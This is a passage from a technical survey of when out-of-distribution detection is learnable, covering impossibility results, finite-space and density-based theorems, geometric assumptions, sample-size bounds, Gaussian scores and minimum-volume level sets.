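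However, the missing number is non-uniformly learnable. The learner can keep drawing until new examples almost always repeat old ones, then accept only the numbers it has seen, which never include m. If 100 new draws in a row all repeat numbers it has already seen, the false alarm rate is probably below 5%, since a higher rate would produce such a run less than 0.6% of the time. The learner may have to run this test many times, so it should require longer runs in later tests to keep the total chance of stopping too early below δ. It needs about 3,000 draws to reach a 5% false alarm rate when n is 1,000, and about three million when n is a million.

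### Gaps too narrow to see

This strategy depends on inputs repeating. If ID inputs are spread continuously over an interval, a new example almost never equals an old one, so the learner has to accept some inputs it has never seen. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that in this case, disjoint supports don't guarantee even non-uniform learnability.

The proof starts with ID inputs that are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and outliers that are all at 2. The learner must stop on this domain, so for some number M it almost always stops within M draws. A second domain has a gap of width w cut out of the interval, with the gap's probability moved to a separate point at 3 and all the outliers placed at a point y inside the gap. The supports are still disjoint. A sample of M draws from the new ID distribution misses the point 3 with probability (1 − w)^M, and such a sample could just as well have come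 from the intact interval. If M is 1,000 and w is one millionth, the learner has only a 0.1% chance of seeing any sign of the change. It will therefore stop as before and return the same kind of detector.

Suppose these detectors accept, on average, a share a of the interval. On the domains with a gap, the false alarm rate is then about 1 − a. The miss rate is the probability that the detector accepts y, which is also a when averaged over all positions of y. The average risk is therefore about

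$$(1-\pi)(1-a) + \pi a,$$

which is never less than the smaller of π and 1 − π. Garov and Chaudhuri state a lower bound of π(1 − π), because they count only false alarms on the intact interval and only misses on the interval with a gap. At π = 0.5 their bound is 0.25, while counting both kinds of error on the same domain gives 0.5. No algorithm can guarantee a lower risk across all these domains than a detector that ignores its data.

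Garov and Chaudhuri use the gap domains, rather than the missing number, as their counterexample to the conjecture. Their version has two fixable slips. First, their candidates accept only the interval from 0 to 1 minus a single point, so they all reject the point at 3, which has some ID probability, and none is perfect. Using candidates that accept the whole line except for one point fixes this and keeps the VC dimension at 1. Second, they pair each ID distribution with every possible outlier position in its gap. A candidate that flags only one point can't handle all of these, so the compatibility condition fails in the form that Fang and colleagues gave it. Keeping only the outlier at the midpoint of each gap restores the condition. The impossibility proof still works because every point strictly between 0 and 1 is the midpoint of some sufficiently narrow gap.

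Real outliers seldom lie in a gap a millionth of the interval wide, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that analysing average rather than worst-case domains might give more positive results. But averaging alone is not enough, because the 0.45 in the cell example is already an average over all possible arrangements. That example is hopeless because a cell's neighbours give no information about whether it is ID. A known minimum distance between the two supports would change this, because each ID example would then rule out outliers near it.

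## What must the set of candidate detectors contain?

The impossibility theorem for disjoint supports assumes candidates that can accept an unlimited number of inputs, so it doesn't apply when the input space is finite. Fang and colleagues show that detection can then be learnable, but only if the hypothesis class contains almost every possible detector. They also prove two results that place weaker conditions on the class but stronger conditions on the distributions.

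### Every labelling but one

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, the detector only has to separate ID from OOD, and the domain space contains every pair of distributions with disjoint supports. Suppose also that one candidate detector labels every input ID and that, for each input, some candidate labels it OOD. Detection is then learnable under risk if and only if the set of candidates contains every way of labelling the inputs as ID or OOD, except possibly the one that labels them all OOD.

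With three possible inputs, a, b and c, there are eight labellings, and the class needs seven of them. Suppose it lacks the detector that accepts a and flags b and c. Let every ID input be a, and let the outliers be either all b or all c. The learner can't tell which, so, as in the previous section, it can only succeed by returning a detector that accepts a and flags both b and c, which the class lacks. The same argument works for each of the six labellings that accept something and flag something. The seventh accepts everything and is in the class by assumption. The eighth flags everything and is unnecessary because at least one input is always ID.

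Seven labellings are enough because the learner can memorise, as it could with the missing number. It accepts the inputs in its sample and flags all others, so it misses no outliers. Its false alarm rate is the total probability of the ID inputs it hasn't seen. An input with probability p is absent from n examples with probability at most $e^{-pn}$, so it adds at most $p\,e^{-pn}$ to the expected false alarm rate. This is never more than 1/(en), whatever p is. Summing over all |X| possible inputs gives

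$$\mathbb{E}[\text{false alarm rate}] \le \frac{|X|}{e\,n}.$$

With three possible inputs and 100 examples, the bound is 1.1%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 7.4 examples per possible input. The memorising learner can't do much better in the worst case, because a distribution that gives probability 1/n to every input but one, and the remaining probability to that one, nearly reaches the bound.

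When there are several ID classes, Fang and colleagues combine a detector with a classifier that labels whatever the detector accepts. If the detectors include the same labellings as before, detection is learnable with any set of classifiers, provided that the loss for confusing two ID classes is never greater than the loss for flagging an ID input. The learner can then train the detector and classifier separately. If calling a cat a dog were penalised ten times as heavily as flagging an ID input, the best candidate might flag the cats that are hard to recognise, and a detector trained to accept all ID inputs would do worse. The theorem doesn't cover such cases, though many users face them. A hospital, for example, would usually prefer an unnecessary referral to a wrong diagnosis.

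When performance is measured by AUC, the class needs enough rankings of the inputs rather than enough labellings. Suppose the input space is finite and, for every input, some score in the class ranks it below all others. Detection is then learnable for disjoint supports if and only if, for every domain, some score in the class has an AUC of 1. For three inputs, the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b are sufficient. The first gives an AUC of 1 when the ID data lie at a alone or at a and b, and the other two cover the remaining cases. Cutting each ranking at its two intermediate points gives six labellings, and accepting every input gives the seventh.

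### Finitely many ID distributions

The input space can be infinite if the domain space contains only finitely many ID distributions. The class then has to meet the compatibility condition, which appeared in the conjecture discussed in the previous section. For each ID distribution and every ε > 0, there must be a candidate $h_\varepsilon$ such that

$$R_{\text{in}}(h_\varepsilon) \le \inf_{h\in H} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{out}}(h_\varepsilon) \le \inf_{h\in H} R_{\text{out}}(h) + \varepsilon$$

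in every domain with that ID distribution. The choice of $h_\varepsilon$ may depend on the ID distribution but not on where the outliers are.

For example, let the ID inputs be 1 and 3, equally likely, and let the outliers be either all 2 or all 4. One candidate flags only 2 and the other flags only 4. Each domain has a perfect detector, but neither candidate is good in both domains, so the condition fails and the learner has to guess. Adding a candidate that flags both 2 and 4 satisfies the condition.

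Fang and colleagues prove that compatibility is sufficient for learnability under risk if the input space is bounded. Their learner prepares a good detector for each ID distribution before it sees any data. It then measures how far the sample is from each distribution, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, and returns the detector prepared for the closest one. The gap from the best achievable risk shrinks at the rate

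$$\varepsilon(n) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^{1-\theta}}}\right)\quad\text{for any } \theta \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

which is almost as fast as 1/√n, so halving the gap takes roughly four times as much data. The constant depends on how close the two most similar ID distributions are. If two of them differ only on a millionth of their mass, the learner needs on the order of a million examples to tell them apart. This is why the missing-number problem becomes learnable if the numbers have an upper limit, but only with samples that grow with that limit.

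They argue that this setting fits practice because researchers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the theorem is about distributions that the learner knows in advance, and a dataset is only a sample from a distribution. The theorem gives no guarantee to a user whose data come from a distribution that isn't on the list.

The theorem also states that compatibility is necessary, but the proof doesn't work when one ID distribution is paired with infinitely many outlier distributions. Learnability requires a small average gap over samples in each domain, but the proof takes a sample that works in one domain and uses it for all of them. In this case, the claim can also be false. Let ID inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and let all outliers be at one unknown point between 2 and 3. Each candidate accepts [0, 1] and a single point between 2 and 3, and flags everything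 else. Every candidate misses all the outliers in one of the domains, so compatibility fails. But the learner can take its first example x and return the candidate that accepts the point 2 + x. The probability that the outliers are at that point is zero, so the expected gap is zero in every domain. If each ID distribution is paired with only finitely many outlier distributions, a small change fixes the proof, and compatibility is necessary.

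### Must the learner return a candidate?

Garov and Chaudhuri remark that when every domain has a perfect candidate, learnability depends only on the domain space, not on the hypothesis class. They prove that if detection is learnable with such a class, it is also learnable when the learner may return any detector. The converse fails in the example with outliers at 2 or 4. There, an unrestricted learner can return a detector that accepts only 1 and 3, which is perfect in both domains, but a learner restricted to the original two candidates can't succeed.

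A learner is proper if it must return a detector from the set of candidates. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) treats OOD detection with one ID class as learning from positive examples alone. Many of the finite-space theorem's requirements come from properness. For three inputs, the memorising learner succeeds whatever the set contains, as long as it may return a detector from outside the set. The set needs the seven labellings so that it always includes the detector this learner would return.

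Properness matters because people usually choose a detector's form before training it, for example a network of a certain size with a threshold on its energy score. If no setting of the weights gives the right detector, more data won't produce it.

### Densities that are neither too high nor too low

The third positive result allows infinitely many inputs and infinitely many ID distributions, but restricts how the probability is spread. Let μ be a measure of volume on the input space, scaled so that the whole space has volume 1. The density-based space contains domains whose ID density $f_{\text{in}}$ and OOD density $f_{\text{out}}$ satisfy

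$$\frac1b \le \tfrac12 f_{\text{in}}(x) + \tfrac12 f_{\text{out}}(x) \le b$$

throughout the space, for a fixed constant b. Detection is learnable under risk in such a space if the problem is realizable and the hypothesis class has finite Natarajan dimension. The rate is the same as before.

The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. It is the size of the largest set of points that has two labellings, different at every point, such that for any subset, some candidate in the class matches the first labelling on that subset and the second on the rest. With two labels, it equals the VC dimension. Realizability is a stronger condition when there are several ID classes, because the perfect candidate must also classify every ID input correctly.

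A perfect detector can exist only if the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. So at almost every point, only one of the two densities is positive, and it lies between 2/b and 2b. The outliers must cover the whole region without ID data, and that region has a volume of at least 1/(2b) because the outlier density can't exceed 2b. This minimum volume excludes the tiny hole in the weight and height chart from the first section. Because the outliers cover the whole region without ID data, all outlier distributions paired with the same ID distribution have the same support, so a detector that is perfect against one of them is perfect against all of them.

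The learner keeps the candidates that make no errors on the ID sample and returns the one that flags the largest volume, which it estimates with points drawn from μ. This generalises the tightest box. Suppose the chosen detector has a false alarm rate of η. The ID density is at least 2/b on its support, so the ID region that the detector wrongly flags has a volume of at most ηb/2. The perfect detector also fits the sample, so, estimation error aside, the chosen one flags at least as much volume. The OOD region that it wrongly accepts therefore can't be larger than the ID region that it wrongly flags. Since the OOD density is at most 2b,

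$$\text{miss rate} \le 2b\cdot\frac{\eta b}{2} = b^2\eta.$$

ID data can therefore control the miss rate, but how tightly depends on b. A false alarm rate of 0.01% keeps the miss rate below 1% if b is 10, but gives no guarantee about the miss rate if b is 1,000.

For images, b must be enormous if μ treats all combinations of pixel values equally, because nearly all of them look like noise and the theorem requires photographs of cats and dogs to fill at least 1/(2b) of the volume. Concentrating μ on natural images would allow a smaller b, but it would mean assuming that outliers are natural images too, spread over all the kinds that aren't ID.

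A similar theorem for AUC requires a score with an AUC of 1 in every domain, a finite VC dimension for the comparisons between scores, and two mild conditions on the class.

### Neural networks and their scores

Fang and colleagues apply these theorems to fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The hypothesis class is the set of all detectors that a fixed architecture can produce with different weights. A detector may have an extra output for outliers, or it may threshold the softmax or energy score.

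When the domain space contains every pair with disjoint supports, some architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the input space is finite. This holds under both risk and AUC. If the input space is infinite, the impossibility theorem from the previous section applies to every fixed architecture. If it is finite, there are only finitely many labellings, each of which some network can produce, so a large enough architecture can produce them all. Any architecture that contains this one also works.

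The result is sharper in the density-based space with one ID class. If every domain has a best candidate, rather than a sequence of ever better ones, learnability under risk, the linear condition, realizability and compatibility are equivalent for these networks. Learning therefore requires a perfect detector in every domain, which fits the earlier result that a single overlapping domain prevents learning. Under AUC, they prove only that realizability implies learnability and that learnability implies the linear condition.

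*How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) extends this analysis to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The impossibility theorem for disjoint supports also applies to them. The paper then derives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability with transformers of fixed depth or width, using their ability to approximate other functions.

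### How large is a finite input space?

Every input to a digital computer comes from a finite set, so the finiteness condition always holds in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images is

$$256^{3072} = 2^{24576} \approx 10^{7398}.$$

The table shows how many examples the memorising learner needs before its bound on the false alarm rate falls to 5%.

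| Type of input | Possible inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 7,500 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1.05 million | 7.7 million |
| Black-and-white image, 8 × 8 pixels | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Colour image, 32 × 32 pixels | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10⁷³⁹⁹ |

The theorem is useful for short questionnaires. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, its upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 10⁷³⁹³, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1.

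Because there are so many more possible inputs than examples, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner can guarantee a much lower risk than a detector that ignores its data.

The network would also have to be impossibly large. It must be able to produce at least 2^|X| − 1 labellings, but a network with W weights, each stored in 32 bits, can produce at most 2^(32W). For these images, W would have to be about 4 × 10⁷³⁹⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

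These numbers are so large because the domain space includes every division of the images into ID and OOD. In some of its domains, a photograph of a dog is ID and the same photograph with one pixel slightly brighter is OOD. An example therefore provides no information about any other image, however similar.

### What ordinary training does

Fang and colleagues present their network theorems as theoretical support for detectors that threshold the softmax or energy score. The theorems show that, on a finite input space, networks with these scores can represent the right detectors, and that some algorithm finds the right one from enough ID data. But the learner in the proofs memorises its sample, looks up a prepared detector, or flags as much volume as it can, whereas developers train a network to tell ID classes apart and then threshold one of its scores.

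Standard classification training doesn't train the network to be the detector in the theorem. The loss depends only on the outputs for training images, so two networks that agree on those images have the same loss even if one gives outliers low scores and the other gives them high ones. The usual loss doesn't determine the energy score even on the training images, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score but not those probabilities.

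How a trained network behaves on other inputs depends on its architecture, training procedure and data, which the theorems don't describe. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on supervised classifiers make errors that larger models and more data don't remove, because high uncertainty and unusual features are not the same as coming from another distribution. This is consistent with the learnability theorems, since another algorithm may learn to detect outliers even if training a classifier and thresholding its scores does not.

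## Which assumptions about distance, smoothness and shape are enough?

A learner that has seen only ID data can catch every OOD input by flagging any input that might be OOD. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure considers every domain whose ID support contains the whole sample, and accepts an input only if it is in none of these domains' OOD supports. The true domain is one of those considered, so the detector never accepts an OOD input. The remaining question is how many ID inputs it wrongly flags.

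The answer depends on the domain space. In the medium-build example, any man outside the tightest box could be an outlier, so the procedure returns the tightest box. If the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint, every input outside the sample could be an outlier, so the procedure memorises the sample.

The learner can measure its detector's false alarm rate on fresh ID examples. If that rate tends to zero on every domain as the training data grows, the learner can keep drawing data until the measured rate is low enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is then non-uniformly learnable, though there may be no limit on the amount of data needed that holds for all domains.

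*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* gives an exact criterion from 1989 for domain spaces in which the ID inputs lie in some region from a known class and outliers may be anywhere outside it. The cautious detector accepts only inputs that lie in every region of the class containing the sample. Detection is uniformly learnable if and only if the class of finite intersections of regions has finite VC dimension. Axis-aligned rectangles meet this condition because two overlapping ones intersect in another. Half-planes have VC dimension 3 but don't meet it, because their finite intersections include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of a finite set of points on a circle.

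The intersection may not belong to the class, and a proper learner must choose a region that does. Suppose each region consists of 0 and one other whole number, and the sample contains only zeros. The cautious detector accepts just 0, but a proper learner must accept a second number. If it always picks the same one, every outlier may be that number. If it picks at random from a list of a hundred numbers, it accepts any given outlier at most 1% of the time. The paper proves that proper learning is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension and such a list of candidates exists for every sample, with a length that depends only on the error allowed.

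The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's results for assumptions about geometry. All of them also assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | What the detector accepts | ID support of limited size | No limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Supports more than τ apart | Balls around the examples | Uniform | Non-uniform |
| Smooth OOD density | Cells containing an example | Uniform | Non-uniform |
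| Smooth ID density | Cells containing many examples | Uniform | Non-uniform |
| Convex ID support, two or more dimensions | – | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Convex ID support and an ID density | Convex hull of the examples | Non-uniform | Non-uniform |

### Supports a known distance apart

Suppose the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart and the learner knows τ. The learner can then accept every input within τ of an ID example and flag the rest. It will accept no outliers, however small the sample, because every outlier is more than τ from every ID example.

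To bound the false alarm rate, assume that the ID support has a diameter below R. In d dimensions it fits into a cube of side 2R, which divides into about $M = (2\sqrt{d}\,R/\tau)^d$ small cubes of side τ/√d. The diagonal of a small cube is τ, so a single example inside it makes the detector accept the whole cube. Cubes that each hold less than ε/M of the ID mass hold less than ε between them, so the learner can afford to miss them all. For the others, the argument for the tightest box applies, with up to M cubes in place of four strips. It shows that

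$$N = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

examples keep the false alarm rate to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (Garov and Chaudhuri's appendix has ε where δ should be inside the logarithm.)

Without the limit R, no single sample size is enough, because the points 2τ, 4τ, 6τ and so on can be divided between ID and OOD in any way. But the learner can first estimate a radius from the data. It draws (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples, which is 148 for ε = δ = 0.05, and measures the distance from the first example to the farthest one. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the ball with this radius around the first example contains all but at most ε/2 of the ID mass. The learner then applies the bounded method inside the ball. The total sample size depends on the domain, but the learner can calculate it after these first draws.

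Knowing τ is essential. In the gap domains that ruled out learning under disjoint supports, the outliers were always a positive distance from the ID data, but that distance could be arbitrarily small. A user who guesses too large a τ may accept outliers and cannot detect the mistake from ID samples.

Statisticians have studied this detector since 1980, when Devroye and Wise used a union of balls to estimate the support of a distribution. They proved that the estimate converges to the true support if the radius shrinks to zero more slowly than $n^{-1/d}$, as *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) recounts. This schedule doesn't require knowing τ, since the radius eventually falls below any positive distance. But without τ, the learner can't tell when the radius has fallen below it, and so can't tell when it is safe to stop collecting samples.

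If the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues accepts inputs whose nearest training example is within τ, the region it accepts is exactly the union of balls. If it uses the k-th nearest example instead, the only change is that a cube must contain k examples rather than one. Fang and colleagues remark that nearest-neighbour detection is consistent for far-OOD data, meaning that its risk converges to the best achievable, if the input space is compact (closed and bounded) and the ID classes are learnable in the ordinary sense. The feature vectors of Sun and colleagues all lie on a sphere, which is compact. With enough data, their 95% threshold falls below any τ and the misses disappear, but the false alarm rate stays at 5%, and consistency requires it to shrink as well.

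The distance assumption must also hold in the space where the detector measures distance. Two photographs can differ in most of their pixels and still have nearly the same features, as Li and colleagues' cats and dogs did. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a bound for this kind of failure. If ID and OOD features differ little in the directions in which ID features vary most, and there is little variation in the other directions, then nearest-neighbour distances can't differ much between the two groups. This is because moving a feature vector changes its distance to the training data by at most the length of the move.

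### The cost of dimension

The number of balls needed to cover a region of size R grows like (R/τ)^d. For R/τ = 10, that is about 10² in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. The proof above uses more cubes than this, because each cube is small enough to fit inside a ball. The last column of the table gives the proof's sample size for ε = δ = 0.05.

| Dimension | (R/τ)^d | Cubes in the proof | Examples |
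|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 100 | 800 | 155,000 |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10³⁹ | 2 × 10⁴² |

A better proof could lower these numbers, but not by enough to matter. A ball of diameter 10τ has room for at least 5^d points that are all more than τ apart, and the domain space includes every way of dividing these points between ID and OOD. The no-free-lunch argument from the third section applies when there are at least three such points per example. So in twenty dimensions, no learner can guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2 with fewer than about 3 × 10¹³ examples.

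Letting the radius shrink as the sample grows requires just as much data. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) reports that, under some conditions on the shape of the support, the error of the Devroye–Wise estimate shrinks like $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$. Halving the error therefore takes roughly $2^d$ times as much data, a factor of about a million in twenty dimensions.

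These figures apply when the ID data fill the space. Only the cubes that contain ID data matter, so if the data lie on a smooth three-dimensional surface inside a 512-dimensional feature space, the number of cubes that matter grows roughly like (R/τ)³. This may be why distance-based detectors work in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that real features have such a simple structure.

### Smooth densities

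A known distance between the supports excludes outliers that come arbitrarily close to ID data. A smoothness assumption allows such outliers but limits how many there are. A density f is Hölder continuous with exponent γ > 0 and constant C if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

for all x and y. When γ = 1, this means that the density never rises or falls more steeply than C.

Suppose first that the OOD density is Hölder continuous with known exponent γ and constant C. The density is zero throughout the ID support, so at a distance t from an ID input it is at most $Ct^\gamma$. In one dimension with γ = 1, a gap of width w in the ID data can contain at most a fraction Cw²/4 of the outliers. For C = 10 and a gap one millionth wide, this fraction is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The assumption therefore rules out the domains in which every outlier lies in such a gap.

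The learner now chooses τ, divides the region into cells of diameter τ, and accepts each cell that contains an example. The OOD density in an accepted cell is at most $C\tau^\gamma$, so the miss rate is at most $C\tau^\gamma$ times the volume of the region. For an interval of length 1 with C = 10 and γ = 1, cells of length 0.001 keep the miss rate to at most 1%. For the resulting 1,000 cells, the formula for N from the distance case gives about 200,000 examples when ε = δ = 0.05. With γ = 1/2, the same bound on the miss rate requires a million cells.

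If the ID density is the smooth one, it must fall to zero on the way to any outlier. A cell that touches the OOD support then holds very little ID mass, at most some small amount B, and the learner can recognise such cells because they contain few examples. It accepts a cell only if the cell contains at least 2BN of the N examples. If the cells are small enough, those holding less than 4B of the ID mass add up to less than ε, so flagging all of them is affordable. Garov and Chaudhuri show that

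$$N = \frac{3}{B}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to sort the remaining cells correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. In the interval example, B is 10⁻⁵ and N is about three million. That is fifteen times as many as before, because the learner has to estimate how full each cell is rather than find one example in it. In return, it misses no outliers at all.

Both methods are uniform if the ID support has a limited diameter. Otherwise the learner first finds a ball that holds most of the ID mass, as in the distance case, and the result is non-uniform. The number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension.

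Neither assumption is easy to justify. The assumption that the OOD density is smooth concerns data the learner never sees. For the ID density, Garov and Chaudhuri point out that standard distributions such as the Gaussian are smooth enough, but a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so no outlier distribution can have a support disjoint from it. A uniform ID density over a box isn't smooth enough, because it drops abruptly at the edge.

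### Convex supports

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex set that contains every example. *Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal density support* (2013) describes the hull as a natural estimator of such a support. Because the hull lies inside the support, a detector that accepts only points in the hull never accepts an outlier.

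In one dimension the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest. It misses a little ID mass at each end, but (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples keep the total missed mass below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 5% loss and 95% probability, that is again 148 examples. Learning is uniform even with no limit on the length of the interval.

In two dimensions, the hull can have a false alarm rate of at least 99%, whatever the sample size. Suppose 99% of the ID mass lies evenly on a circle and 1% lies evenly inside it, so that the support is the full disc. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at the sampled points. These points have no mass, so the polygon covers at most 1% of ID inputs.

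A less cautious learner could accept the whole circle, but it would then miss outliers in other domains. Cut a thin slice off the disc with a straight line, and put all the outliers at one point on the arc that has been removed. What remains of the disc is still convex. If the slice is thin enough, the sample almost certainly looks as if it came from the full disc, and the learner accepts the outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that detection isn't even non-uniformly learnable under convexity alone. (They move the mass of the slice to a point outside the disc, which makes the support non-convex. Scaling up the remaining mass instead repairs the proof.)

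The example depends on mass that sits exactly on the boundary. The boundary of a convex set has zero volume, so an ID distribution with a density puts no mass there, and the hull then works. The proof uses Tukey depth, which for a point x is the smallest ID mass in any half-space whose edge passes through x. A point in the interior of the support lies in the hull if every such half-space contains an example. Half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so a large enough sample hits all those with mass above λ at once. Garov and Chaudhuri's bound for this is of order

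$$\frac{d}{\lambda}\,\ln^2\frac{d}{\lambda},$$

with a constant that depends on δ. The hull then contains every point deeper than λ. Every interior point has positive depth, so the share of ID mass outside the hull goes to zero as the sample grows.

How fast the hull grows to cover the ID inputs depends on their distribution. If they are uniform on a disc, the hull of $n$ draws wrongly flags a fraction of about $3.4/n^{2/3}$ of them on average, which falls to 5% after about 560 draws. If nearly all the mass lies in a rim one millionth of the radius wide, the hull needs well over 2,000 corners, each of them a sampled input, to cover most of it, and thinner rims need more. Limiting the size of the support doesn't help, because the rim can be arbitrarily thin in a disc of any size. Learning is therefore only non-uniform, even though the support is convex and bounded and has no mass on its boundary.

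### Smoothness relative to a reference distribution

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, avoid assumptions about geometry by comparing the test distribution D* with a reference distribution D from which the learner can draw examples. They require that

$$D^*(S) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,D(S)^{1/q}$$

for every set S, with known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q ≥ 1. A region that is rare under the reference must also be rare at test time. If q = 1 and σ = 0.1, a hole that holds a millionth of the reference distribution receives at most one test input in 100,000, so overlooking it costs little.

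Under this assumption, every class of ID regions with a finite VC dimension V is uniformly learnable, including the half-planes that failed earlier. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs about

$$\frac{V+\ln(1/\delta)}{(\varepsilon\sigma)^{2q}}$$

examples from each of the ID and reference distributions. Dimension enters only through V, which is d + 1 for half-spaces, so the cost no longer has to grow exponentially. The density-based theorem of Fang and colleagues bounds the test density from above and below, whereas this result needs only the upper bound. The learner solves a series of constrained optimisation problems. It isn't proper, and the paper shows that no proper learner can succeed in general.

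The hard part is then choosing the reference distribution. A reference that mixes the test distribution equally with any other distribution would satisfy the condition with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, but ID data alone can't confirm that a given reference covers the outliers that will occur.

### Gaussian classes

An explicit model of the data is another way to avoid covering the space with balls. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that each of k equally common ID classes is Gaussian, with its own mean $\mu_i$ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. With 10 classes and 512 features, the model has about 136,000 parameters, which is many, but far fewer than the balls needed to cover a 512-dimensional space. Their score is

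$$\text{GEM}(x)=\log\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(x-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_i)\Big).$$

Up to a constant, the GEM score is the logarithm of the ID density, so a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on the density. The softmax score can be high where the density is low. With two classes centred at 2 and −2, each with standard deviation 1, an input at 6 gets a higher softmax score than an input at the centre of either class, although hardly any ID data occur near 6. The Mahalanobis score keeps only the largest term of the sum in GEM, so the two scores are nearly equivalent. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, both missed 57% of outliers at a false alarm rate of 5%.

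Morteza and Li also assume for their guarantees that the outliers are Gaussian with the same covariance. ID and OOD then overlap everywhere, so no detector is perfect, and the theorems concern the difference between the average exponentiated scores of ID inputs and outliers. The average for outliers goes to zero as the outlier mean moves away from all the class means, with distance measured relative to Σ, and the difference vanishes as the outlier mean approaches them.

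Their simulations also show that detection gets harder with more dimensions, even at a fixed distance. For example, a single class might have unit variance in every direction, with outliers centred ten standard deviations from its mean. In d dimensions, the squared distance from the class mean averages d for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of √(2d), and d + 100 for outliers. In 100 dimensions, the extra 100 is large compared with that standard deviation, and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate misses almost no outliers. In 1,000 dimensions, it misses about 30% of them.

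More classes also make detection harder. Morteza and Li place the outliers at the centre of k classes whose means lie at distance r in mutually perpendicular directions, and prove that the difference in average scores between ID inputs and outliers shrinks as k grows. With unit variances, their formula gives a negative difference when r is below $2\sqrt{\ln(k-1)}$, which is about 3 for ten classes and 4.3 for a hundred. The outliers then lie, on average, where the ID density is higher than at a typical ID input, so even an exact estimate of that density would tend to score them higher.

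## When is it right to flag inputs of low density?

The classical approach to novelty detection estimates the region where ID data concentrate and flags everything else. This approach makes an implicit assumption about outliers, and if that assumption is wrong, the detector can miss nearly all of them even when the ID density is known exactly.

### The smallest region that holds most of the data

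Let f be the ID density. A density level set is the region where f(x) > γ for some threshold γ. A user rarely knows which γ to choose, but usually knows how many false alarms are tolerable. The minimum-volume set starts from that number. It is the smallest region that holds at least 1 − α of the ID mass:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \{\mu(G) : P(G) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

Here P is the ID distribution and μ is a reference measure, usually length, area or volume. For a standard normal distribution and α = 5%, the minimum-volume set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which holds 95% of the mass. The half-line above −1.645 also holds 95% but is infinitely long.

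A minimum-volume set is a density level set, apart from points whose density exactly equals the threshold. Suppose a region includes a spot where the density is 0.1 and leaves out a spot where it is 0.2. Replacing a piece of the first spot with a piece of the second that has half the volume keeps the mass the same and makes the region smaller, so the original region was not the smallest with that mass.

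Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, estimate this set from n ID examples. Their rule considers a class of candidate regions with VC dimension V. Among the candidates that contain at least a fraction 1 − α − φ of the examples, it picks the one with the smallest volume. The tolerance is

$$\varphi = \sqrt{32\,\frac{V\ln n + \ln(8/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's share of the sample is within φ of its true mass. In that case, the best candidate with true mass 1 − α passes the test, so the chosen region is no larger than that candidate. The chosen region also has true mass at least 1 − α − 2φ, so its false alarm rate is at most α + 2φ.

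This bound holds for every ID distribution, but it is loose. For rectangles in the plane and δ = 0.05, reducing φ to 1% takes about 23 million examples. Scott and Nowak also study regions built from grid cells, which have a separate formula for φ. On a 15 × 15 grid with 10,000 examples, φ is about 9%. In ten dimensions, keeping φ at 9% with the same resolution takes about 25 trillion examples. A refined rule based on decision trees does better when only a few features affect the density. Its error then shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of relevant features, even if we don't know in advance which ones they are.

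The guarantee covers the false alarm rate and the volume, but not the miss rate. A small volume implies few misses only if outliers rarely fall in small regions.

### Classifying data against a reference

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, turn the estimation of a level set into ordinary classification. They scale μ to a total of 1, so that it is possible to sample from it. ID examples get one label and artificial points drawn from μ get the other. If h is the ID density relative to μ, and the two groups have weights 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ/(1 + ρ), the probability that a point x is ID is

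$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}.$$

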